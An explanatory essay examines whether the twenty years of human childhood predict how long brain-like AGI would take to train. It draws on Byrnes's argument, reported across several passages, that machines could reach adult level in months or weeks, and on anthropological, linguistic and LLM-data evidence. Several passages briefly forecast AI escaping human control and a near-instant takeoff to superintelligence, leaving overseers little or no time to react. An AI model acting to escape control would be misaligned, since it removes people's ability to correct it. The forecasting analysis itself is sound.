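# Do human learning times predict how fast brain-like AI would improve?

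## What is the childhood comparison, and what does the reply claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can work out unfamiliar things for itself across the range of tasks people can learn. Most companies pursuing it build on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that engineers first train to predict human-written text. A smaller group of researchers expects AGI to come from learning algorithms similar in principle to the human brain's. Such a system, which nobody has built, is called brain-like AGI. If its algorithm resembles the brain's, it is natural to base a forecast on how children develop. By this comparison, the machine should be about as able as a five-year-old five years after someone invents the algorithm, match a ten-year-old after ten years, and reach adult ability in about twenty.

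In 2024, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to the safety of brain-like AGI, rejected the inference that brain-like AI would take years to train because children take years to learn, though he called it tempting. He argued in section 3.3.2 of an open response to the AI and neuroscience researcher Dileep George that a machine could get through a childhood's worth of learning much faster than a child does, and that training one to adult ability would more likely take months than years.

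### Who said what

George has spent his career on AI that borrows from the brain. He co-founded the companies Numenta in 2005 and Vicarious in 2010, and moved to Google DeepMind in 2022. In May 2024 Daniel Faggella interviewed him for *Dileep George* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Trajectory subtitled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor". According to Byrnes, George returned more than once to the idea that AGI will develop gradually, so people will notice problems as they come up and adapt. Byrnes wrote his response to argue against that idea. The year-for-year timetable is Byrnes's own wording of a thought that might make someone share George's confidence, and he did not attribute it to George.

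George had earlier made a different argument. In *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all* (World Economic Forum, January 2016), he predicted that human-level AI would be "created slowly, over a long period of time" because the research was difficult. He argued that building a machine that could imagine, reason and adapt like a person still required fundamental discoveries and years of work by teams of scientists. Each step would be of public and commercial interest, so its developers would probably announce it. This argument is about how long the research would take, and it leaves open how long the finished algorithm would then need to learn.

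George has allowed for surprises even in the inventing. In *Dileep George*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode from when the language model GPT-3 was new, he said that forecasts can miss in either direction, and recalled a 1900 newspaper article that put human flight perhaps a century away, three years before it happened. While discussing mortality, he also said that a clone of a person would lack that person's experience, whereas a copy of an artificial system can keep everything the original has learned. This counts against the childhood comparison, because every child has to learn from the beginning, while developers would have to train only one machine and could then copy it.

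The pace of training matters because George's hope of adapting depends on it. If a brain-like AGI matured at a child's pace, people would have more than a decade between a system with a five-year-old's abilities and one that could do an adult's work. They could use that time to study its misbehaviour, argue about rules and try out remedies. If training takes a few months, that interval shrinks to weeks or a few months, and Byrnes doubts that many people would be paying attention to the immature system anyway. He focuses on the time between when the new algorithms cause problems obvious to everyone and when they could permanently escape human control. In 2024 he guessed that this might last a couple of years, and thought it could plausibly be zero.

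In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that researchers build a "child machine" and educate it instead of trying to program an adult mind directly. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, has traced to Turing what he calls the oldest dream in the field, a machine that "starts like a baby and learns like a child", as Jarret Bencks reported for MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025). Tenenbaum still pursues it because, he argues, a human child is the only known learning system that reliably grows into full human intelligence. That argument could justify copying how children learn without implying that a machine would take as long as a child does.

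### What George and Byrnes agree on

The two researchers disagree about pace even though they agree on much else. Both expect LLMs to be the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI. George has compared the companies that build them to the successful airship makers of the early 1900s, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. He told Fridman that more text and bigger models would give a better model of the world of text. He thought this was a poor substitute for a model of the world, since nobody bothers to write down that walking forward is easier than walking backward.

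Both also believe that human intelligence owes most of its power to a single learning algorithm that runs, with minor variations, throughout the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The tissue that handles such seemingly different tasks as vision, movement, language and reasoning has much the same structure throughout. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. George told Fridman that the same arrangement of layers and columns recurs at each level of the visual system.

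On this view, the cortex runs a human-level algorithm, meaning a learning algorithm that could reach adult human ability if it got suitable experience. A newborn has such an algorithm too, and can do almost nothing. A machine on its first day would be in the same position or a worse one, because the algorithm knows nothing before training. People who hear "human-level AI" usually picture the trained result, an adult-level system, which can do what a competent adult can do. Getting from the algorithm to that system requires training from scratch, which starts from random settings with nothing yet learned, and the childhood comparison is a claim about how long this training takes.

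Some researchers would dispute the assumption that a child starts out blank. Tenenbaum holds that people are intelligent from the beginning and build on that, and his MIT colleague Jacob Andreas credits evolution with putting infants in a state from which they learn so well. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker have long argued that some mental abilities are inborn. If they are right, a child begins its twenty years of learning with a head start from evolution. A machine with random settings would then need more than a childhood's worth of experience, unless its designers worked out what the head start consists of and built it in. The need for more experience would make the year-for-year timetable too short, along with any estimate that divides the length of a human upbringing by the machine's speed advantage.

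George now has the means to test the shared view. In February 2026, Jed McCaleb announced that George was leaving Google DeepMind to head AGI research at the Astera Institute, which McCaleb co-founded (McCaleb 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Astera has committed over $1 billion to its brain-inspired effort over the coming decade. McCaleb argued that commercial money concentrates on scaling up transformers, the network design behind LLMs, while brains do several things he found missing from the systems of the time: they hold on to a goal through a long series of actions, learn from a handful of examples, and keep learning. Researchers call this last ability continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after the first training without losing earlier knowledge. Astera's programme page, *Neuro-AI*, lists first among its research problems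 how an agent learns from experience and keeps adapting. It also includes the question of what engineers can learn from the structure of the neocortex about learning from little data. A separate group under the neuroscientist Doris Tsao studies the brain itself, and the two groups are meant to supply each other with questions.

Byrnes is also a research fellow at Astera, but he works on what motives such a system should have and wants that problem solved before anyone finds the cortical algorithm. He is somewhat less sure than George that LLMs will fall short. In an early 2026 conversation with the podcast host Liron Shapira, the *interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he said he no longer used the word "plateau" for what LLMs would do, and conceded that their progress would have surprised him if he had been forced to predict it. He still expected another kind of algorithm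 to overtake them. The childhood comparison and his reply to it concern only that case, because a child's development isn't the relevant precedent if LLMs or their descendants reach AGI on their own.

### The missing step in the inference, and the reply

A five-year-old has had five years of experience, and a machine with a similar algorithm might well need a similar amount. But predicting how long that would take in calendar time also requires assuming that the machine gains experience at the same rate as the child.

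Two measures of time help to keep this apart. Subjective time is the amount of experience a learner goes through, measured by how long a person would need to live it. Wall-clock time is time as an outside observer measures it. The ratio between them is the speed-up factor:

speed-up factor = subjective time ÷ wall-clock time

The essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives an example from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation needed to simulate a brain from birth to adulthood and counted that span as "30 subjective years". If the simulation runs ten times faster than a real brain, those 30 years take three calendar years. It would take 30 calendar years only if it ran at exactly the brain's speed, which the algorithm doesn't require. The faster run uses the same total number of FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer), so the machine must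 perform ten times as many per second.

Byrnes's reply leaves the amount of experience alone and goes after the rate. As a series of premises, with the conclusion last, it runs like this:

1. Part of human learning consists of reading, watching videos, thinking things over and sleeping. A machine could do all of these faster than a person, by a factor of 10 or even 100.
2. A machine could practise physical skills in a virtual world that runs faster than the real one. Byrnes's examples are bouncing a ball, looking around a room and steering a robot body from a distance.
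3. No virtual world can contain the full complexity of the real one. But where the machine needs real people, real laboratories or real broken equipment, several copies of it can learn at the same time and pool what they have learned.
4. Therefore "months of training" is a much better guess than "years of training" for the way from random settings to the level of a competent adult.

The first premise includes sleep because that is partly when brains carry out consolidation, the process that turns recent experience into lasting knowledge. If a machine needs some counterpart to consolidation, faster hardware might also shorten the equivalent of a child's hours of sleep.

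Children are far more sample-efficient than LLMs, meaning that they learn much more from a given quantity of data. The developmental psychologist Laura Schulz, speaking at the same MIT event as Tenenbaum, likened the gap between the data behind the language model GPT-4 and what a child receives to the population of Tokyo against the people in the room. Byrnes assumes that a brain-like algorithm would share the child's advantage. The argument doesn't require the machine to be a better learner than a child, because it could learn the same amount from each hour of experience and still finish sooner by getting through the hours faster.

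The timing depends heavily on which end of Byrnes's range one uses. Twenty years of experience would take two years at a speed-up of 10 and about ten weeks at a speed-up of 100, so a uniform speed-up of 10 is too slow for his "months". He needs a speed-up of 100 for a good part of the curriculum, or the copies have to make up the difference.

The copies matter more to the argument than their place in the list suggests, because it relies on them for everything that will not go faster. Byrnes imagines ten copies talking to ten different people for an hour, after which the developers merge the changes that each conversation made to the connections in that copy's network. Byrnes admitted that the machine would learn somewhat less this way than from holding the conversations one after another, but he expected the loss to be small, especially when the conversations were about different topics.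 That seems a reasonable guess for ten separate subjects. It is a weaker one where each lesson depends on the one before, as when someone needs the result of one experiment to decide what to try next, because copies running experiments at the same time cannot use each other's results. Byrnes wrote only that the merging could "presumably" be done, and nobody has been able to try it because the algorithm does not exist yet.

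The list divides experience by what slows the learner down: its own processing, physical practice that a simulation can stand in for, and dealings with the world that no simulation can replace. None of the three remedies speeds up experience that has to happen both in the real world and in sequence. The reply easily holds if adult competence needs only a few weeks of such experience, but if it needs several years, training takes several years however fast the machine reads. Byrnes offered his conclusion in 2024 as the better of two guesses and did not calculate a total.

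In June 2025 Byrnes made a bolder guess. *Foom & Doom 1* says that training from random settings to adult level would take "maybe a couple weeks", which is about 500 times faster than a twenty-year upbringing. His reasons had also partly changed. In 2024 he had gone through the kinds of things a person learns from, whereas now he relied on how little computing he expects the new algorithms to need and how easily engineers could spread the work over many processors. He also argued that nobody would sit through a year-long training run if they could spend a few months making the algorithm faster and then finish the same run much sooner. This is plausible, but an outside observer would have to add those months of engineering to the training time. Byrnes expects developers to do most of that work early, while the new algorithms still look irrelevant to AGI.

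### Three clocks

Arguments about whether AGI will come "gradually" often go wrong because three different lengths of time hide behind the word.

One timescale is how long it takes to invent a human-level algorithm. George was referring to this in 2016 when he predicted slow progress and many milestones, and Astera's decade of funding is a bet on the same timescale. Byrnes does not think success is close either. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, but added that nobody really knows.

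Training time runs from when somebody switches on the algorithm to when the system can do what a competent adult can do. Both the childhood comparison and Byrnes's reply, which estimates months and later weeks, are about training time. We can infer very little about it from invention time. An algorithm that took neuroscientists fifty years to find might learn everything an adult knows in a month. Byrnes similarly expects a long and uncertain search followed by quick training.

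Improvement time is the time between a system that matches adults and one that clearly surpasses them. Human childhood offers no guide to it, because people stop at adult level. Byrnes's estimates cover a similar interval, but theirs starts well before the system reaches adult level and so includes some or all of the training time. In 2025 he guessed that getting from the first results that look relevant to AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, would take researchers between 0 and 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that starts from LLMs, puts millions of person-years of research into the same gap. Byrnes allowed between zero and two calendar years for the step from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. He did not rule out that the first training run to produce anything impressive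 would continue past human level, perhaps within the same week.

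## Why does it take a human about twenty years to grow up?

The childhood comparison uses the length of a human upbringing to estimate how long the brain's learning algorithm needs. That works only if children take twenty years to grow up because they need that long to learn. But they also have to grow a body and a brain, which might account for most of the time. Anthropologists have argued for decades over why human childhood is so long, and their evidence is a good test of this assumption.

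*A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) puts the average age at first birth at 19.7 years for hunter-gatherer women and 14.3 for wild chimpanzees. Young chimpanzees also have skills to learn, but they never learn to talk, and they still need fourteen years. If time to maturity depended only on how much there was to learn, the gap should be far wider than five years.

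### Energy, skill and exploration

One explanation for the length of human childhood is the amount of energy the brain uses. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) used existing brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood, and compared this with how fast children gain weight. The brain's glucose use rises from 52.5% of the body's resting energy needs in boys and 59.8% in girls at birth to a peak of about 66% and 65%, which PsyPost reported comes at four to five years old. Researchers had assumed the share was highest at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. Children's bodies grow most slowly at the age when the share peaks. From then until puberty, the brain's demand falls and growth speeds up in proportion.

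The two curves match closely, but this doesn't prove that the brain's energy use slows the body's growth. If it does, a machine would avoid the constraint, because it has no body to grow and its owners can buy as much electricity as its hardware can use. Kuzawa, however, links the energy explanation to learning. In Harvard University's *Inquiry & Impact*, he described how the energy demands of childhood learning slowed growth during human evolution, which then left more years for learning before adulthood. On that account, some of the brain's energy goes to learning, and a machine would have to do the equivalent work. It could do that work as fast as its power supply and processors allowed, whereas a child's brain is limited by the energy a small body can get from food.

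Kaplan and colleagues argue that human childhood is long mainly because children need time to learn how to get food. Humans live on foods that are rich but hard to get, such as game and deeply buried roots. In the three foraging societies with suitable data, no children produced as much food as they ate until their mid to late teens. By 15 they had eaten over a quarter of the food they could expect to eat in a lifetime but had acquired less than 5% of the food they would ever acquire. Adults supply the difference, and the children make up for it decades later by feeding children of their own.

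This theory looks like the best support for the childhood comparison, but the mathematical model behind it gives a different answer. Let *P* be the amount of food an adult can produce, which rises with *t*, the years spent developing, and let *μ* be the yearly risk of death. Another year of development raises *P*, but it also adds a year in which the youngster may die before having any children. Natural selection should settle on the *t* at which

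(d*P*/d*t*) ÷ *P* = *μ*

In the model, childhood should end when another year of development would raise adult production by the same percentage as the yearly risk of dying. If that risk is 1%, development should continue until another year adds only 1%. So *t* is the number of years after which further development stops being worthwhile, not the time needed to learn the skills. If predators or disease became less dangerous, childhood would lengthen even though the skills stayed the same. *P* also combines a child's gains from learning with its gains from getting bigger.

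Supporters of the "grandmother hypothesis" think learning matters much less. They argue that human lives became longer because older women who fed their grandchildren left more descendants, and that childhood lengthened along with lifespan. In their view, children spend the time growing, and pick up adult skills quickly once they are full size.

In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that childhood is long because it gives people a protected period to try out a wide range of ideas before they have to earn a living and use what they know. She compares this to computer algorithms that must balance searching against exploiting what they have found. There is good evidence that children explore more than adults do, though *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* says the cause of the later shift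 is unclear. If Gopnik is right, a brain-like system may also need to search broadly before narrowing down, but her idea doesn't determine how many years the broad phase must last. Children need years of protection because they can explore only as fast as their bodies allow, and a system in training doesn't need that protection because it doesn't have to earn a living.

### Practice or size?

Older children forage better than younger ones, but they are also bigger and stronger, so the improvement alone is weak evidence of learning. Some Hadza children in Tanzania had spent years at boarding school and missed much of the usual practice in the bush, which let researchers separate the effect of practice from that of growth. When the researchers paid foragers to take part in tests, those who had been to boarding school did no worse than the others at digging up tubers or hitting a target with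 an arrow. Women and men were equally efficient at digging, although women have far more practice at it. Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, count the boarding-school result as evidence against the expectation that more experience makes a better forager.

The result is striking, but digging and target archery may be easy enough to learn in a fraction of a childhood, and the tests left out the hardest thing a Hadza man does: finding a large wild animal and getting close enough to kill it. Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006), in *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, studied that kind of skill among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. They interviewed 59 men and boys about 420 hunting trips, held archery contests, and measured strength directly. None had been to school, so differences in schooling could not distort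 the comparison between ages.

Tsimane males have at least 90% of their adult height, weight and strength by age 20. Their archery scores followed body weight, which agrees with the Hadza tests. Other parts of hunting took longer to master. Hunters noticed the most tracks, sounds and smells in their mid-twenties, met the most prey at about 37, were most likely to make a kill at 39, and brought home the most calories per hour at about 45. Gurven and his co-workers concluded that the hardest skills can take another ten to twenty years after a man reaches full size. They attributed 45 to 55% of the improvement in calories per hour between ages 10 and 40 to getting older, and the rest to getting bigger.

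That is the closest this literature comes to a direct estimate of learning's share, but it is rough. Age stands in for experience, which nobody measured. Older boys are also heavier and taller, so when the analysis included age together with weight or height, neither age nor body size had a statistically significant effect on the calories.

A much larger sample gives a flatter curve with an earlier peak. Koster, McElreath and colleagues pooled about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites in *The life history of human foraging* (2020). Their average hunter peaks at 33, but has 89% of his maximum skill by 18 and stays at or above that level until after 56. The typical peak age ranged from about 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia. Some hunters had half the skill of others in the same community.

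Someone who thinks learning is quick can point to the 89%, and someone who thinks it is slow can point to the fifteen further years of improvement. We can't tell from the records who is right, because for most hunters they include no personal information except age, so "skill" covers muscle and stamina as well as knowledge. The Aché of Paraguay alone supplied over 14,000 of the records. The data also come mostly from adults. As Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy point out, only 7% of the observations came from people under 20 and 0.2% from children under 10.

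Pretelli and colleagues used published data on 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. The average child brings in about 20% as much food as a 20-year-old by age 5, and about 50% by age 10. Children are nearly as good as adults at collecting fruit well before they finish growing, while their returns from tubers and game keep rising through the teens. Children therefore take longer to become good at getting foods that are harder to get, as a learning theory predicts. A theory based on strength predicts much the same, since digging and hunting also take more muscle than picking fruit. The researchers attribute the gains to "an unknown combination of learning and growing".

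Pretelli, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2023) then tried to measure the parts separately on the Tanzanian island of Pemba. In *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania*, they tested what young people knew about local plants and animals with 50 questions, 27 pictures and a request to name every creature they could think of. They also measured height and grip strength, and followed foragers on 370 trips. They could not detect an effect of a person's own knowledge on how much that person brought back. This may be partly because the children forage in groups, where one child's knowledge helps everyone. The scarcity of successes is another limit, since only 31 of the 724 snares the young hunters set caught anything.

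Studies since 2000 suggest that people become competent foragers earlier than older work indicated. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) reviews newer work in which Hadza children often gathered more calories in a day than an adult needs, and the Tsimane had acquired most of their skills by 20. Ratings of *high* proficiency in producing food still rose into people's forties. Because competence comes before mastery, a forecast about AI that can do "what a competent adult can do" should use the age of competence. However, foraging data tell us little about how long it takes to become a competent accountant or engineer, jobs closer to those people have in mind when they talk about AGI.

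### How long people go on learning grammar

Physical strength doesn't help people learn grammar, so language avoids the main difficulty of the foraging studies. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker's *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018) analyzed results from an online grammar quiz that nearly 670,000 people took. It used their scores, their ages and the ages at which they began learning English to estimate how the underlying ability to learn grammar changes over a lifetime. That ability stays high until about age 17.4, much later than most researchers had supposed, and then drops. People who start between 10 and 18 learn quickly at first, but the decline sets in before they reach the level of native speakers, according to MIT News. The EL Gazette reported that people took around 30 years to reach their personal best.

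People take thirty years to finish learning grammar, but the last gains are small ones that a quiz can detect and a listener would hardly notice. Children hold fluent conversations 25 years earlier, so the twenty-year timetable is not necessarily too short. The study also doesn't show that a learner *needs* thirty years. It counts calendar years, during which people hear and read English at whatever rate their lives supply it. Someone who met ten years' worth of sentences in one year might learn much faster, and the quiz cannot rule this out. A machine's daily supply of language need not resemble a child's, though how fast it could take that language in is a separate question.

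The estimate of 17.4 years is open to doubt. Chen and Hartshorne (2021) re-examined it in a replication paper and wrote that such a new kind of data and analysis called for caution. *The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* reports that other researchers put the end of the sensitive period for grammar as early as three and a half. Adults make faster progress than children when they begin a second language, but children more often reach a native-like level, according to the *Study protocol* for a brain-imaging project on second-language learning. Whatever changes in late adolescence therefore seems to affect the level a learner can reach more than the speed of their early progress.

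### Which parts of the brain's timetable would a machine need?

The brain changes physically on a schedule throughout childhood. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* reports that the number of connections between nerve cells peaks at two to three years old and then declines, that the brain reaches adult size at around six, and that nerve fibres keep gaining insulation rapidly until ten. Some of these changes may be steps of the learning algorithm, while others are probably needed only because the brain is built out of cells.

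The slow growth of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, is the easiest part of the delay to attribute to biological tissue. Myelin makes signals travel faster along a fibre, and a wire on a chip carries signals at full speed from the first day. But different regions of the cortex mature at different rates. If a late region benefits from staying slow until earlier ones have learned something worth passing on, an engineer might have to imitate the delay by switching on parts of the network in sequence.

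Pruning, the removal of surplus connections, is a better candidate for part of the algorithm. If a brain grows too many connections and keeps the ones it uses, then removing the rest is a form of learning. Engineers could copy this rule without waiting for cells to grow and retract their branches.

Critical periods, the windows in which experience reshapes some part of the brain most easily, are the hardest to classify. Closing a window might protect basic skills from being overwritten, so that later learning can build on them. It might just as well save energy, in which case a machine could leave every window open. Nobody has shown which explanation is right. For grammar, according to the EL Gazette's account of the 2018 study, the hormones of puberty come at the wrong time to explain the decline, but the continuing development of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and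 self-control, might fit.

Even if the whole schedule turns out to be necessary, a machine could go through it in fewer years. It would still need to go through the stages in the right order, with enough experience in each. At a speed-up factor of 100, pruning that begins after three years of a child's experience would begin after eleven days, and a window for grammar that closes at 17.4 years would close after about nine weeks.

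The designers would still have to discover the schedule. Genes can time a child's developmental stages by age because children everywhere gather experience at roughly similar rates. For a machine that runs at a different speed, the designers would have to define each stage by the amount of experience instead, and a stage that ended too soon could spoil everything learned after it. Finding the right schedule might take many failed runs. Those runs would mostly add to the time needed to invent the algorithm, and would not slow the training run that finally worked.

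### The able fifteen-year-old

Byrnes gives a simpler reason to think twenty years is too long. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* he observed that the smartest 15-year-olds are much better programmers than most adults, even though they haven't spent every minute learning as efficiently as possible. He called Cotra's figure of 30 subjective years "way overkill" for AI that transforms the world, though he expected the reduction to be less than a factor of ten. Going from 30 years to 15 cuts the time by a factor of two, and any further reduction has to come from using those 15 years more efficiently.

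A teenager who programs well may have been practicing for three or four years, in the evenings. The years before that were spent partly on learning to see, walk, talk and read, which programming depends on, and partly on waiting for the rest of the class, rewatching films and sleeping, though some learning may happen during sleep. A well-chosen course of experience could plausibly be half as long, but nobody has tested this by raising a child that way.

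Programming better than most adults at 15 is less impressive than it sounds, because most adults have never tried to learn. It takes a few years of interest and some talent. Professionals are a better comparison, and few 15-year-olds would outperform them. Teenagers who program better than most adults are also rare. They show what the human algorithm can do in fifteen years in an exceptional brain, but the first machine to run something like that algorithm might be set up more like an average brain.

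Programming also suits the young. A program runs or fails within seconds, so a beginner can make thousands of mistakes in a year and learn from each. Judging whom to trust, when to abandon a project or how a colleague will take bad news brings slower and vaguer feedback, and few people would let a gifted 15-year-old run a company. Foraging societies seem to take a similar view. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* notes that !Kung women of the Kalahari are responsible mothers of two or more by their mid-twenties, but their families typically still help to feed them.

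The reason teenagers lack judgement affects whether a machine would go through the same phase. If the cause is an immature prefrontal cortex, a machine might not. If the cause is that they haven't yet seen enough decisions turn out well or badly, a machine would need that experience too, and it could get some of it only as fast as events happen in other people's lives. The evidence on childhood does not separate these two causes any better than it separates strength from skill in hunters.

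### How much of the twenty years is learning?

No study establishes a minimum time for learning. The Hadza tests suggest that people can miss years of practice at simple physical skills without performing noticeably worse. In the Tsimane data, about half of the improvement in hunting between ages 10 and 40 appears to come from something other than body size, and much of that comes after 20. Children keep learning grammar throughout childhood, at a pace that may be set by how much language they encounter.

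It is therefore safer to treat twenty years as an upper estimate than as a measurement. About that much ordinary experience, including sleep and idle hours, is enough to turn a newborn into a competent adult. A machine without the newborn's inherited advantages might need more. Ten years of well-chosen experience is a reasonable guess at what the learning itself requires, but only a guess. Anyone who wants to test Byrnes's claim severely should assume the full twenty years and ask whether a machine could get through them in months.

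## How much faster could a machine read and watch than a person?

Reading and watching should be the easiest part of those twenty years to speed up. Books and recordings already exist, so the learner doesn't have to wait for them as it would for a person's reply or an experiment's result. How long a machine would need depends on how fast it takes in the material and how much it learns from each word. Today's LLMs read far faster than people but seem to learn far less from each word, though researchers disagree about how much less.

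### How fast people read and listen

In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), the psychologist Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. Textbooks had long given the average as 300. Beginners read far more slowly. One early researcher of eye movements recorded about 40 words a minute for a first-year pupil and 369 for a college senior.

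Human reading speed is limited partly by the eye, which takes in seven or eight letters at each stop and makes about four stops a second, or roughly 280 words a minute. A machine that receives text directly would avoid this limit. But Brysbaert found that people reach their limit at about the same speed when they listen, which suggests that the bottleneck is understanding language, not moving the eyes. A review of experiments with sped-up recordings found that comprehension declines slowly up to about 275 words a minute and faster after that. In one experiment, listeners understood less of a formal lecture when researchers sped it up at all. Since audiobooks run at 140 to 180 words a minute, a person can listen at somewhat under double speed before losing much comprehension.

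If Brysbaert is right, giving a brain-like machine a text feed instead of eyes would speed up its reading very little. The machine would read faster than a person only if its hardware ran the whole learning algorithm faster than a brain does, which depends on how much computing the algorithm needs.

### A childhood's worth of words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. He counts in tokens, the words and fragments of words that LLMs process. Four tokens make about three English words, but the estimate is too rough for the difference to matter here. Reading that much at Brysbaert's average speed would take

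200,000,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 840,000 minutes ≈ 14,000 hours

or about 580 days without a break. At a speed-up factor of 10 it would take two months, and at a factor of 100 about six days. Whether the machine would retain what it read at that pace is a separate problem.

Much of the saving doesn't depend on reading faster than a person. A child encounters those 2,000 words an hour at an average of only 33 a minute, and only while awake. A learner that read day and night at an ordinary adult's pace would get through eighteen years of language about eleven times faster than the child did. But the six days cover only the language and leave out most of the childhood, including what the child sees and does between words. A toddler who hears "cup" is often looking at one or reaching for it, and learns much of what the word means that way.

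Video could supply some of the rest. A recording contains the same frames at any playback speed, so the limit would again be how fast the machine could process them. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood. That is far more than 200 million, but still small by the standards of LLM training.

### Fast reading with little learned per word

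The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for V3, an LLM it released in December 2024. According to its technical report, 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips processed 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, or a trillion every 3.7 days. That is about three million tokens a second, roughly 600,000 times as fast as a person reads. Each chip processed text almost 300 times as fast as a person. Together, the chips would process a person's 200 million tokens in about a minute, and 100 billion tokens of sights, sounds and words in about nine hours.

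V3 also needed about 74,000 times as much text as a person encounters while growing up. Patel estimates that the leading models in 2026 are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He points out that companies can afford this because they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of conversations.

Byrnes's argument requires a system that learns about as much per word as a person does and also runs at machine speed. Neither property is enough alone. A system that read 100 times faster than a person but needed as much text as V3 would take almost 900 years to finish. If a system learned like a person but also ran at a person's speed, it would still need 580 days for the reading alone, and much longer for everything else. No existing system has both properties across anything close to the range of things people learn.

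Combining them may be harder than it looks, because V3's speed depends partly on how it learns. Its chips read many passages at the same time. For most of the run, they processed about 63 million tokens between adjustments to the network's connections, so a network trained this way would adjust itself about three times in a childhood's worth of language. Children can use a word they learned at breakfast to understand a sentence at lunch. A brain-like learner that also learned from each experience before going on to the next would have to process experiences quickly one at a time, and V3's three million tokens a second are no evidence that it could.

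### Is the gap in learning real?

Patel thinks the gap is enormous and doubts that it has closed much in recent years. He thinks AI companies have improved their models mainly by giving them more and better data. He says hundreds of experts for each skill write worked examples and marking schemes. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each one.

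He also notes that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, and argues that rivals catch up quickly because they can extract data from a public model more easily than they can copy its training methods. This is weak evidence, since methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. The experts' examples are stronger evidence, because a model has already read far more than any person by the time it sees them.

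Other writers attribute most of the gap to unfair comparisons. An adult who picks up a new skill in an afternoon has two decades of earlier learning to draw on, whereas the network often starts from random settings. Once trained, an LLM can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, likewise notes that networks look roughly as efficient as people in narrow like-for-like tests, such as learning to translate an unknown language from one grammar book. Gwern finds this puzzling because it makes it harder to understand why the initial training needs so much data.

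Researchers can alter a video game so that players' earlier knowledge no longer helps them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game and versions of it with the usual cues removed. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, hid which surfaces a character could stand on, made things with the same function look different, or rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. Each change slowed people down substantially. When the researchers masked the main object cues together, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Players explored almost at random, and many reported resorting to memorising moves. A reinforcement-learning program, tested on a smaller related game, did about as well without most of these cues as with them, because it had never used them.

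In this game, what people already knew made them at least ten times faster. The test didn't remove all of that knowledge, since players still knew how to steer a character and expected objects to persist. Prior knowledge can't explain Patel's totals for text, because his 200 million tokens are counted from birth and already include the two decades of earlier learning. If the gap is an illusion, the missing data must come from somewhere else.

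Evolution may help explain why children can learn from so little data. Patel replies that the human genome is far too small to store anything like the trained connections of a leading LLM, which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue. The genome's size rules out inheriting a trained brain, but a compact set of useful biases could still save a child a great deal of data.

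The senses are another candidate. A child's eyes take in far more raw data than its ears, and by some estimates more than the text in a leading LLM's training set. Patel, Gwern and Byrnes all answer that people born blind or deaf are about as intelligent as anyone else. Gwern adds that most of what people see is repetitive and predictable. Children don't seem to make up for that by choosing their experiences cleverly, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times. The intelligence of blind people is convincing evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on the quantity of visual data, but it doesn't show whether some contact with the world is necessary, because blind children still touch, hear and move.

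A third possibility is size. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts leading models at around 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that play a similar role. Larger networks need less data to reach the same level. The best-known formula for this, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and which researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

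*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments, with *α* about 0.34 and *β* about 0.28. If developers divide a fixed amount of computing between size and data in the best way, the term for size comes out at *β*/*α*, or about 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large network would make the size term disappear. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without making the predictions worse, which allows developers to cut the data by a factor of

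1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten and compares it with a gap of thousands to millions. He concludes that humans are on a different curve, which follows if predicting text fairly measures what people learn, but it probably doesn't. As Gwern points out, even GPT-2, a small LLM from 2019, appears to predict the next token better than people do, and people are far better at nearly everything else. We can't use the formula to estimate how much data a very large network would need to learn those other things.

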